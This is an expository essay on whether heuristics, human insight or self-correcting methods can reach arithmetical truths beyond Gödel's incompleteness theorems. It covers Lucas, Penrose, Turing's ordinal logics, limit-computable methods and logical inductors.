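Some statements seem almost certain although nobody has proved them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) gave several examples on his blog page *Archive for October, 2022*, including the twin prime conjecture and the claim that the digits 0 to 9 occur equally often in π. He wrote that nobody had any idea how to prove either, but that on statistical grounds it would take "a ludicrous conspiracy" to make either one false. One might hope that every true statement has a convincing explanation of this kind, even if it has no proof.

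Aaronson showed that a program cannot use heuristics to get past Gödel's theorem under two conditions: a program can check explanations of why statements are true, and only true statements have convincing ones. Let E be a program that accepts or rejects proposed explanations of statements. E can contain anything that fits in a program, such as a neural network trained on every proof that mathematicians have admired. Now let S be the sentence "E accepts no explanation of this sentence". If S were false, E would accept an explanation of a false statement, which the second condition rules out. So S is true, and E accepts no explanation of it.

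S can refer to itself in the same way as the Gödel sentence, through a program that searches for explanations that E accepts rather than for proofs.

Aaronson concluded that E is a proof system, even though nobody called it one. The incompleteness argument needs only soundness and a program that can do the checking. It doesn't require the sequence of small steps from axioms to a theorem that the word "proof" suggests.

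As with the Gödel sentence, the conclusion that S is true depends on an assumption, here that E never accepts an explanation of a falsehood. If E is a large neural network, we can be no more confident that S is true than that E will never make this particular mistake, and a good record on other statements is only indirect evidence of that.

### Giving the program axioms

We can build a formal theory from E even though E has no axioms. A program can list every statement that E accepts by running E on every pair of a statement and an explanation in turn. We can then take the listed statements as axioms and use the ordinary rules of logic.

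A formal theory needs a program that can recognise its axioms, but E's list only lets us confirm that a statement is on it, by waiting for the statement to appear. If it hasn't appeared yet, we can't tell whether it will. William Craig got round this in 1953 by replacing the nth statement on the list with n copies of itself, joined by "and". If the third statement is "7 is prime", the corresponding axiom is "7 is prime and 7 is prime and 7 is prime". To test whether a text is an axiom, a program counts the copies, runs the listing until it has produced that many statements, and compares the last one with the statement copied in the text. The joined copies are logically equivalent to the original statement, so the theorems stay the same.

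By the general form of Craig's theorem, if a program can list a theory's theorems, then the theory has a set of axioms that a program can recognise. These axioms are clumsy, but the proofs need not be much longer. Pudlak gives a version for proof systems whose proofs can be checked quickly, in which the length of proofs grows at most polynomially.

Craig's theorem leads to a stronger conclusion than Aaronson's sentence S does alone. Everything that follows logically from true statements is true, so the theory built from E's list is sound. We can add the axioms of PA if it doesn't already prove them. The halting argument then shows that some program runs forever although the theory doesn't prove that it does. So some truths don't follow even from all the statements E accepts taken together.

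The same reasoning applies to a program that starts with PA and keeps adding whichever axiom its heuristic favours, forever. If all the added axioms are true, the program may soon prove Goodstein's theorem and the consistency of PA, neither of which PA can prove. But another program can list the theorems of all the stages together, so by Craig's theorem they form a single formal theory, which has its own unprovable truths.

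### Arguments that might be wrong

A plausibility argument gives some reason to believe a statement, but further thought might overturn it. Aaronson credits the computer scientist Paul Christiano with extending the argument to this case. Let J be a program that accepts or rejects plausibility arguments, and let R be the sentence "J accepts no plausibility argument for this sentence". If R is true, it is a truth for which J accepts no argument. If R is false, J accepts a plausibility argument for a falsehood. That isn't a contradiction, because many false statements have had decent arguments in their favour, but it is odd, as Aaronson says, because J's acceptance of the argument is enough to refute R.

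A crude example shows how this can happen. Suppose J accepts that a program never halts if the program is still running after a million steps. Let Q be the program that runs J on the statement "Q, run on its own text, never halts", and stops if J accepts. J simulates the first million steps of Q's run, which itself takes at least a million steps. Q can't stop until J finishes, so Q is still running after a million steps. J therefore accepts that Q never halts, and Q then halts.

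Christiano's argument rules out any program J that has both of the following properties:

- J accepts an argument for every true statement.
- J never accepts an argument for a statement that this very acceptance refutes.

The argument doesn't rule out either property on its own. A program that accepts everything has the first, and any sound proof checker has the second. The argument also doesn't set a minimum error rate. There is a troublesome sentence for each J, but J could still be right about nearly every statement that mathematicians care about. A program could also correct its mistakes.

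In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed a kind of program that allows for correction. Their *heuristic estimator* takes a statement and a set of arguments and always outputs a probability, which new arguments can change. A proof checker, by contrast, can only report that a statement is proved, refuted or undecided. One property they wanted is that the estimate should agree with a valid proof once someone supplies it.

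Self-reference still makes a mistake unavoidable here. Take the sentence "Given no arguments, the estimator puts the probability of this sentence below one half". If the estimator outputs 0.7, the sentence is false, and if it outputs 0.2, the sentence is true. The first estimate is on the wrong side of one half in both cases. But anyone can settle the sentence by running the estimator, and an estimator that respects proofs must correct its estimate to 0 or 1 when it receives the record of that run.

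Christiano and colleagues listed six desirable properties for an estimator, but when they wrote, they knew of none that had them all. They didn't require each new argument to improve the estimate, because they thought a valid argument could sometimes make it worse.

### Three ways out

A method that reaches every truth of arithmetic has to give up at least one of three things.

1. It can give up soundness. The million-step rule accepts every true statement of the form "program p never halts", including those that no proof in PA or ZFC can establish. It also accepts that a program which counts to ten million and then stops will never halt. A method of this kind is useful only if its errors are rare, or if people can tell where they are likely to be.
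2. It can give up checkability. The theory that takes every arithmetical truth as an axiom does this. To use this way out, we would need a source of verdicts that no program can reproduce. Some people have proposed human insight or a physical process.
3. It can give up final answers. A program can answer "p never halts" while p is running and change its answer if p stops. For every p, the answer it settles on is correct. But while the answer is "never halts", nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it will change.

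## Can mathematicians see truths that no program could?

The best-known argument that people can see truths no program could starts from Gödel's theorem. A consistent theory can't prove its Gödel sentence, but we seem able to see that the sentence is true.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to refute mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. His reasoning comes down to five steps:

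1. A machine has a finite number of parts and of types of operation. We can therefore write its starting assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules of inference.
2. The statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal theory.
3. If this theory is consistent and has enough arithmetic, it doesn't prove its Gödel sentence G.
4. A human being can see that G is true.
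5. The human being can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the machine isn't an adequate model of the mind.

We could build a second machine that has G as an axiom, but Lucas argued that this machine would have a Gödel sentence of its own. He said the same about a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever, because some finite rule must generate them and a mind can take that rule into account. Turing had objected that a person who wins in this way beats only one machine, not all of them at once. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first, by naming a single machine that can do everything a mind can. Lucas then has to find a fault only in that machine.

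### Knowing that a theory is consistent

The argument fails at step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the theory is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional as well as we can. To conclude that G is true, we also have to know that the theory is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that PA is, but Lucas needs to know this about whatever theory the mechanist names.

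Suppose the mechanist names PA with Goldbach's conjecture as an extra axiom. If the conjecture is false, PA can refute it, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the theory is consistent. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so nobody knows whether the theory is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, made this point with the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved statement about how the primes are distributed. Anyone who could tell whether any given theory is consistent could also tell whether a statement is true whenever it is the kind that can be refuted if false. No program can do that, so anyone who assumes at the start that minds can do it is assuming Lucas's conclusion.

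Lucas knew that his argument depended on consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including G, so Lucas couldn't find one that such a machine fails to produce. He replied that people contradict themselves by mistake and not as a settled policy. He argued that they don't assert just anything, and that they give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency, because thought would otherwise be impossible and we can resolve not to tolerate contradictions.

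But resolving to remove contradictions doesn't show that none remain. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. Even if we knew that we were consistent, we would also need to know that the mechanist's theory describes us before we could conclude that the theory is consistent.

Accepting a theory's Gödel sentence on trust can also make the theory inconsistent, even if the sentence is true. Take the theory F that consists of PA and the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". F is consistent if PA is, so F's Gödel sentence is true. But this sentence implies that F is consistent, and therefore that PA is, which contradicts the added axiom, so adding the sentence to F makes F inconsistent. The logician Feferman used this example in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* to correct the physicist Roger Penrose, who had assumed that this couldn't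 happen. A mathematician with a false belief of this kind could become inconsistent in the same way.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion about an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and proves only truths. Let K be the set of all statements this mathematician could ever prove.

1. Suppose that some program lists exactly the statements in K.
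2. Then K is the set of theorems of a sound formal theory with enough arithmetic.
3. So there is a true statement that K doesn't contain. K doesn't contain its negation either, because the negation is false.
4. No proof that a human mind could conceive would settle this statement.

So either no program can match the mathematical mind, or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both. Gödel called this a "mathematically established fact", and he described the unsolvable problems as questions about equations in whole numbers. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he didn't think he could prove either. According to the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, Gödel had claimed as early as 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians.

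Gödel thought that both alternatives were evidence against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which looks like a finite machine. If there are unsolvable problems, mathematics can't be only our creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he has created. This second inference is weak, because programmers create their programs, yet Turing showed that no general method can determine which ones halt.

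The disjunction leaves open the possibility that the mind is a machine. Koellner examined this possibility using axioms for the idealised mathematician's knowledge, which he made deliberately generous to Lucas's side. The mathematician knows every truth of pure logic, though most of these have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. The mathematician can also draw conclusions from known statements, knows only truths, and knows which statements he or she knows. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had worked out what such axioms imply about three claims:

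| Claim | Status given the axioms |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly the statements in K | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The mathematician knows that some machine does this | Consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mathematician knows does this | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

In the same way, we can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. The third claim is contradictory because a mathematician who knew that machine M produces exactly K would also know that M is sound, and could then prove that M is consistent, a statement that M can't produce.

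In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that we are machines but can't know which machines we are. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted the first claim had refuted only the third. Feferman quotes a more basic doubt from the logician George Boolos, who found it far from obvious what it means to say that someone's mind is a Turing machine.

### Penrose's two arguments

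Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians don't find truths by an algorithm they could know to be sound. This much follows from Gödel's reasoning. To show that they use no algorithm at all, Penrose also had to rule out an algorithm whose soundness they can't recognise. He argued that we could inspect its axioms and rules one at a time, since mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they found fundamentally dubious.

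Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that a program that simulates a brain needn't resemble a list of axioms and rules. Craig's theorem lets us convert the program into a formal theory, but the theory may be as complicated as the program. If someone gave us code as long as a telephone book and said that it described our own mathematical thinking, we would have no way of seeing that it was sound, even if it did describe how we had always reasoned.

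Penrose thought that we recognise the soundness of theories from PA up to set theory by understanding what they are about. Feferman pointed out that few philosophers of mathematics share this view of set theory. Logicians can also support a theory by showing that it is consistent if a second theory, which mathematicians have better reasons to accept, is consistent. Such a proof can give us grounds for believing a Gödel sentence without special insight into infinite sets.

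Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. He noted that mathematicians reach proofs by heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, not by searching through every text. But AI systems also find proofs without such a search, and Gödel's theorem still applies to them.

Penrose's second argument, which he restated in his reply to critics (Penrose 1996), doesn't depend on inspecting the theory. In it, "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of proof available to humans".

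1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On our supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from "I am F" by my own methods. F′ has the same methods and the same assumption, so it should be able to prove the sentence.
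5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever theory F may be.

Chalmers found this much more challenging than the first argument. He thought the flaw was in step 2, where I claim to know that my own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction, even for a believer who isn't a machine. Let N be the sentence "I do not believe N", and take a believer who can do arithmetic, draws conclusions and is aware of his own beliefs.

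1. If I believed N, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe what N says, namely that I don't. My beliefs would be contradictory.
2. I am certain that my beliefs are not contradictory, so I conclude that I don't believe N.
3. That is exactly what N says, so now I believe N.
4. By step 1, my beliefs are contradictory.

No step mentions a program, so when Penrose reaches his contradiction, we have no more reason to reject the assumption that I am F than the assumption that I know I am sound.

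Penrose answered that the trouble comes from letting the believer judge every sentence. He imagined one that judges only claims of the form "program p never halts" and accepts exactly the true ones. Since N isn't a claim of this form, the believer never has to judge it and can trust itself without contradiction. This is a good answer to the charge that self-trust is always inconsistent. But Penrose's believer is infallible by definition and does what no program could, and the dispute is over whether mathematicians are like that.

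The second argument also uses truth and provability in ways that logicians have struggled to make precise. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that the argument seems to require a notion of truth that applies to every sentence, including sentences about truth, and that its premises are then inconsistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructed a theory that handles such sentences without contradiction. In this theory, Gödel's disjunction is provable but neither half of it can be proved or refuted, and Penrose's argument is invalid. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* (2018) gives a theory in which Penrose's strategy works, but rejects the result as implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of that theory.

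### Axioms that keep becoming evident

Ten years after his disjunction, Gödel (1961) proposed in *The modern development of the foundations of mathematics* that mathematicians can extend their knowledge by clarifying the meaning of their basic concepts. They can't do this with definitions alone, because definitions would need further undefined concepts. He recommended Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, in which we attend to our own acts of using a concept. He compared the result to the moment when a child first understands a logical inference. In his view, new axioms that don't follow from the old ones become evident again and again, and a machine can't imitate this. He thought that every clear yes-or-no question in mathematics might be solvable in this way.

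As Gödel said, the incompleteness theorems don't exclude that hope, although the computer scientist Leonid Levin has since argued that informal methods can't complete arithmetic either. The remark about machines is harder to defend, because a program can also keep adding axioms that don't follow from the earlier ones, such as consistency statements. Gödel couldn't prove the half of his disjunction in which no machine can imitate us. He would have needed to show that no program lists all the axioms that could ever become evident to us.

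Axioms that seem evident can also be false, as those of naive set theory were. Gödel himself had once been less confident. Feferman quotes an early lecture in which Gödel said that the axioms of set theory, taken as meaningful statements, presuppose a Platonism that "cannot satisfy any critical mind". *Gödel and Turing on mathematical intuition* (Beccuti, 2024) quotes a paper from about 1953 in which he allowed that mathematicians may accept an axiom because it succeeds in applications, as physicists accept a hypothesis. A program could also weigh evidence from applications.

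### Turing's ordinal logics

In his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) tried to find out how much mathematics depends on intuition. He divided mathematical reasoning between two faculties. *Intuition* makes spontaneous judgements that don't result from conscious reasoning. *Ingenuity* helps intuition by arranging statements, figures or drawings so that each intuitive step is beyond serious doubt. In a formal theory, ingenuity means choosing which of the permitted steps will lead to the proof, so heuristics that guide a search for proofs belong to ingenuity. In principle, a search through all possible proofs makes ingenuity unnecessary, or as Turing put it, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Because of incompleteness, such a search can't also replace intuition.

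Turing's idea was to add consistency statements in stages. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is consistent, and so on. Stage ω collects the axioms of all the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that the stage-ω theory is consistent, and the process continues through larger ordinals. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an *ordinal logic* as a uniform effective way of assigning a formal theory to each notation for an ordinal.

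The notation matters because, to say in the language of arithmetic that the stage-ω theory is consistent, we have to refer to its infinitely many axioms through a program that lists them. Different programs can list the same axioms, and PA may be unable to prove that they do. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that the properties of the infinite stages depend significantly on the choice of notation.

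Turing proved that for every true refutable-if-false statement, some notation for ω + 1 produces a theory that proves the statement. This looks like a way round Gödel's theorem, but a version of the trick behind it shows why it isn't. Let E be a program that lists the axioms of a theory U. E includes the axioms of PA and also checks the even numbers one by one. After each number that is the sum of two primes, E adds the next of Turing's consistency statements. If E ever finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, it adds the axiom "U is consistent". (A program can refer to its own text, so E can refer to U.) Now add the axiom "U is consistent" to U itself, and call the result V. V proves Goldbach's conjecture:

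1. Suppose that the conjecture is false. Then E finds a counterexample, and U has the axiom that U is consistent.
2. By the second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So U is inconsistent.
3. But V has the axiom that U is consistent. So the conjecture is true.

V contains this proof whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. If it is true, E never finds a counterexample, U is the stage-ω theory, and V is a sound theory at stage ω + 1. If it is false, V is inconsistent and proves everything. To rely on the proof, we would first have to know that the E we chose will never find a counterexample, which is what we wanted to prove.

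Turing said that such a completeness theorem is "of no value", as *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) records, and he suggested using only carefully selected notations. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) explains that no single notation can work for every true refutable-if-false statement, because a consistent formal theory would then prove them all, which is impossible.

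Turing had hoped to cover statements like the twin prime conjecture, which is that there is another pair of twin primes beyond every number. Feferman showed in 1962 that adding consistency statements isn't enough to prove all truths of this form, whatever notation we use. Adding the axiom "if the theory proves this statement, it is true" for each single statement isn't enough either. But he found a stronger kind of axiom that is enough. There is one for each property that the language can express, and it states that any number the theory proves to have the property does have it. With a suitable notation, repeated additions of these axioms will prove any truth of arithmetic, at a stage far below the ordinal ε₀ that Gentzen used.

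Feferman's proof also encodes truths in the notations. He showed that one can choose a consistent path through the notations along which these theories together prove every arithmetical truth. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves. This is also a problem for Lucas's view that the mind can always go one step further than a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences. Beyond the finite stages, a mind can do this reliably only if it can recognise which notations stand for ordinals, and Gödel's theorem does not show that it always can.

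### Trusting intuition, and trusting fallible machines

People often argue from incompleteness that we should trust intuition over reason. If no formal theory captures human thought, they say, the mind can reach truths that reason can't, and people who rely only on reason give up some of their powers. If some theory does capture human thought, they add, Gödel's theorem guarantees that there are truths we can't prove, perhaps about God or love, and we need irrational leaps to reach them.

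The second case defeats itself, because a theory that captured all human thought would also capture our intuitions, so intuition couldn't supply the truths that the theory misses. If a sound theory can't prove some truth, it can't prove the negation either, so the lack of a proof doesn't favour either side, and a person who leaps to a conclusion may choose the negation. Gödel's theorem also yields unprovable statements about numbers, not about love. The first case confuses reason with proof in one fixed theory. Someone who accepts Goodstein's theorem because of the argument about ordinals has gone beyond PA and still has reasons. Even if our minds did surpass every program, we would still have to find out which of our intuitions to trust, since Poincaré's false ideas felt as certain to him as his true ones.

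Turing instead argued, in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent. He added that several theorems amount to almost exactly this, but that they don't limit the intelligence of a machine that can make mistakes. Human mathematicians blunder when they try out new techniques, so he thought it only fair to let machines do the same, by giving an occasional wrong answer where they would otherwise give none.

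The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine of this sort, which would adopt unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture as axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that it might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence. The negation is false but may never lead to a contradiction, so the machine might never drop it. Lucas also argued that any rule for choosing axioms would give the machine a Gödel sentence of its own. This objection assumes that a program can list the axioms the machine will finally keep. If the machine can always withdraw an axiom later, there may be no such program.

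## Can a method that changes its mind reach unprovable truths?

Rogers's machine, which adopts unproved statements and drops the ones that fail, isn't bound by the limits on formal theories. One very simple rule of this kind ends up right about every statement that can be refuted if it is false, including those that PA and ZFC can't prove. But nobody watching the machine can tell whether its current answer is final.

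### Believing a statement until a counterexample appears

The rule generalizes the program that answers "p never halts" until p stops. For any refutable-if-false statement, the rule first answers "true", then tests 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it finds a counterexample, it changes the answer to "false" and stops. Any false statement has a counterexample that the search reaches after finitely many steps, so the answer changes at most once and the last answer is always correct.

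The rule covers both "PA is consistent" and PA's Gödel sentence. If PA is consistent, both are true, so a program that follows the rule accepts them from the start and never drops them. Lucas's worry that Rogers's machine might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence doesn't apply here, because the program always starts by accepting the statement that a counterexample could refute.

Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no program can list the statements that the rule accepts forever. A program can list the rejected statements by waiting for their counterexamples, but a statement that has survived a trillion tests may fail the next. Craig's theorem applies only to sets of statements that a program can list, so it can't turn the final verdicts into a formal theory.

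A correction can take extremely long to arrive. The statement "The Goodstein sequence that starts from 4 never reaches 0" is false, but a program that tests it one step at a time will accept it for an astronomical number of steps before refuting it. The argument with ordinals refutes it in a few lines. We also cannot compute how long a statement must survive before we can be sure it is true. If we could, we would apply the calculation to "program p never halts" and so decide whether any given program halts.

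The rule also accepts an inconsistent theory as consistent until a contradiction turns up, so it would at first have accepted naive set theory just as it accepts PA. Its acceptance of PA is therefore no evidence that PA is consistent beyond what the tests themselves provide.

Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, defends the rule by comparing it with the search for proofs. When we want to know whether a statement is a theorem, we can answer "no" until we find a proof and then switch to "yes". This method also changes its answer at most once, and mathematicians accept it, so he argues that they should accept a single change from "yes" to "no" as well. But someone who finds a proof knows that the search is over, while someone who hopes that PA is consistent is waiting for an answer that never becomes final.

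### What such methods can settle

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what a machine could decide if it could change its answer any finite number of times and never had to announce that it had finished. He called the properties such a machine can settle *trial and error predicates*. E. Mark Gold published work on the same idea, which he called *limiting recursion*, in the same journal issue. A program that works this way is a *limit-computable method*.

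Some questions may need many changes of answer. One example is whether the shortest program that outputs a given text has an even number of symbols. We can start with a program that contains the text and prints it, and answer according to its length. We then run all the shorter programs side by side and revise the answer whenever a shorter one outputs the text. There are only finitely many shorter programs, so the revisions eventually stop. But any of those programs that is still running might yet output the text.

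The *limit lemma*, which Goldfarb (2025), in *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models*, credits to Joseph Shoenfield, identifies exactly the sets that limit-computable methods can settle. Logicians call them the Δ₂ sets. A set is Δ₂ if there are two computable tests such that:

- x is in the set exactly when, for some number a, every number b passes the first test;
- x is outside the set exactly when, for some number a, every number b passes the second test.

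(Each test may depend on x and a as well as b.) If a method settles every question about a set, the set is Δ₂, because we can take a to be a stage after which the answer never changes. The converse is more surprising, because it needs nothing more than the believe-until-refuted rule, applied to a list of guesses:

1. List the guesses "0 shows that x is in", "0 shows that x is out", "1 shows that x is in", "1 shows that x is out" and so on.
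2. Each guess says that every b passes a computable test, so a single b can refute it.
3. At each stage, give the answer that goes with the first guess not yet refuted.
4. Some guess on the list is correct, and only finitely many false ones come before it. The program eventually refutes all of those and then stays with the correct guess forever.

Putnam noted that a program could decide exactly the same questions without changing its mind if it could look up the answer to every halting question.

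### Where changing one's mind isn't enough

According to the twin prime conjecture, infinitely many numbers pass a computable test. A method that tries to settle such statements by answering "true" whenever a new example turns up and "false" while waiting for the next one may switch between the two answers forever if there are infinitely many examples.

No cleverer method works for all statements of this type. Let M be any program that keeps giving answers about them, and let L be the sentence "M answers 'false' to this sentence at infinitely many stages". L has the same form as the twin prime conjecture.

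- If M settles on "true", it answers "false" only finitely often, so L is false.
- If M settles on "false", L is true.
- If M never settles, it answers "false" infinitely often, so L is true and M has no final answer.

So M never settles on the right answer about L. Therefore, no limit-computable method is right about all of arithmetic. M may still be right about the twin prime conjecture, just as a program that always answers "true" is right if the conjecture holds.

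A limit-computable method can, however, reach a final verdict on every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting itself. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) describes such a method, based on work by Feferman. The method goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Whether a refutation exists is a halting question, so a program can guess the answer and correct itself later. The accepted sentences form a complete and consistent extension of PA, but the argument about L shows that some of them are false.

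### Theories that withdraw theorems

Mathematicians also draw conclusions from what they accept, which makes the problem harder. In *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, Jeroslow (1975) studied theories that can withdraw theorems. In an *experimental logic*, a program determines at each moment whether a given text counts as a justification for a given statement. As Godziszewski explains, a statement is *recurring* if the logic accepts it at infinitely many moments, perhaps with different justifications. It is *stable* if, from some moment on, the logic always accepts it with the same justification. The logic is *convergent* if every recurring statement is stable. The sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly the Δ₂ sets.

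To build a convergent logic that contains every true refutable-if-false statement, it isn't enough to start with PA, add every such statement until a counterexample appears, and reason from them in the ordinary way. For example, for each n, the claim "there are no twin primes beyond n" is refutable if false. Suppose there are in fact infinitely many twin primes. Then all these claims are false, and the logic will eventually drop each one. But at every stage it still accepts the claims for larger n, each of which implies that there are only finitely many twin primes. So although the logic is eventually right about each claim, it always accepts this false conclusion, on grounds that keep changing.

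Jeroslow proved that every convergent experimental logic that is consistent, includes PA and is closed under ordinary reasoning misses some true refutable-if-false statement.

1. H would contain every true statement of the form "for some a, every b passes this test". For the right a, "every b passes" is a true refutable-if-false statement, and the longer statement follows from it.
2. Let W be the sentence "From some stage on, H never accepts this sentence". W has the form in step 1. If W were true, H would contain it and accept it permanently, which would make W false. So W is false.
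3. H therefore accepts W at infinitely many stages. Since H is convergent, it accepts W permanently from some stage on.
4. "From some stage on, H always accepts W" is then true and also has the form in step 1, so H contains it. But it implies that W is false. H contains both W and its negation, so H is inconsistent.

Godziszewski goes too far in concluding from results like this that the undecidable sentences of arithmetic can't be learned by trial and error. The believe-until-refuted rule learns which refutable-if-false statements are true, whether or not PA can decide them. But no limit-computable method can settle the full set of consequences of PA plus all those truths.

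### Prices for mathematical statements

A program can state a probability and adjust it, instead of switching between "true" and "false". In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley worked out how to do this for every sentence of a formal language. In their setting, a slow process publishes theorems of a theory such as PA, a few more each day. The program publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability.

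Traders are programs that buy and sell at these prices. The time each trader has to compute its orders grows only polynomially with the number of days. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. A loss or gain is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false to the sentences that fits the theorems published so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day can lose money only until the proof appears, and after that it gains 50 cents a day. A *logical inductor* is a program whose prices no such trader can exploit.

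Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. They give each trader a budget, combine the traders into one and find prices at which the combined trader can't profit. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Continuity also lets the construction handle self-referential sentences. For the sentences "The price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", one for each n, the day-n prices approach 50 cents as n grows.

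The prices have many good properties, which are usually proved by showing that a trader could get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of each sentence converges. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The market can also price theorems accurately before they are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. After verifying enough of the claims, Hardy starts to trust the later ones. Similarly, if a fast program generates an endless series of theorems, the market eventually prices the nth one close to $1 by day n, however long its proof is. This suits a heuristic that generates theorems reliably, but the guarantee covers only statements that the theory can prove.

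### The doubt that never goes away

In their *non-dogmatism* theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if a logical inductor works from a consistent theory that neither proves nor refutes a statement, its probability for the statement converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. So a logical inductor that works from PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent.

Suppose the price of "PA is consistent" rose to $1, so that the price of "PA is inconsistent" fell to $0. A trader with $1 could buy one share in inconsistency when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, without spending more than the dollar. PA can't refute "PA is inconsistent", so the theorems published so far never rule out that every one of these shares is worth $1. The trader's possible winnings therefore grow without limit, which means the trader exploits the market.

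But if PA is consistent, all those shares are worthless and the trader has lost the money. The definition of exploitation still counts the trader's winnings, because it depends on what PA can rule out, not on what is true. The doubt about consistency comes from this choice of definition, not from any sign of a problem in PA.

The doubt is also limited. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to $1. Prices therefore approach certainty that any particular search will find no contradiction, although some doubt remains about the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction of any length.

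The believe-until-refuted rule accepts that PA is consistent and, if PA is consistent, is right. In the end, it is better than a logical inductor at reaching the truth about consistency. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that such a rule can go on accepting an inconsistent theory for a very long time. A logical inductor is better at spotting recognisable kinds of inconsistency early. If a fast program generates an endless series of inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to assign a probability close to 1 to the inconsistency of the nth theory by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

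We can remove the doubt about PA's consistency by adding that consistency to PA as an axiom. The inductor's conditional probabilities, given that PA is consistent, are the prices of a logical inductor for this stronger theory. The new inductor assigns probability 1 to the consistency of PA but less than 1 to the consistency of the stronger theory.

### Why no method has both virtues

It would be better to have coherent probabilities that also converge to 1 on every true refutable-if-false statement. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that any computable method whose probabilities converge this way, and which meets some plausible coherence conditions, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true statements of the twin-prime type.

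An argument like the one about W shows how this happens. Let K be the sentence "At infinitely many stages, the probability of this sentence is below 1%". Suppose K is false. Then there is a stage N from which K's probability is always at least 1%. The statement "From stage N on, K's probability is at least 1%" is true and refutable if false, so its probability converges to 1. But it implies that K is false, so K's probability must converge to 0. K's probability is then below 1% at infinitely many stages, which makes K true and contradicts the assumption. So K is true, which means its probability keeps returning below 1% and can't converge to anything higher. The same argument works with any other small percentage.

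Haim Gaifman's stronger condition requires the probability that every number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Mercier and colleagues show that if probabilities respect PA's theorems and meet this condition, every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every falsehood gets 0. No limit-computable method can produce such probabilities, because it would then be right about L.

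Even if a method converges to the truth, that doesn't make its current answer reliable. If we replaced such a program's first trillion answers with random ones, it would still be right in the limit. Logical inductors have the same weakness. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor still meets the definition if all its prices on the 23rd day are set to zero. They call their algorithm impractical, partly because its guarantees may take very long to take effect.

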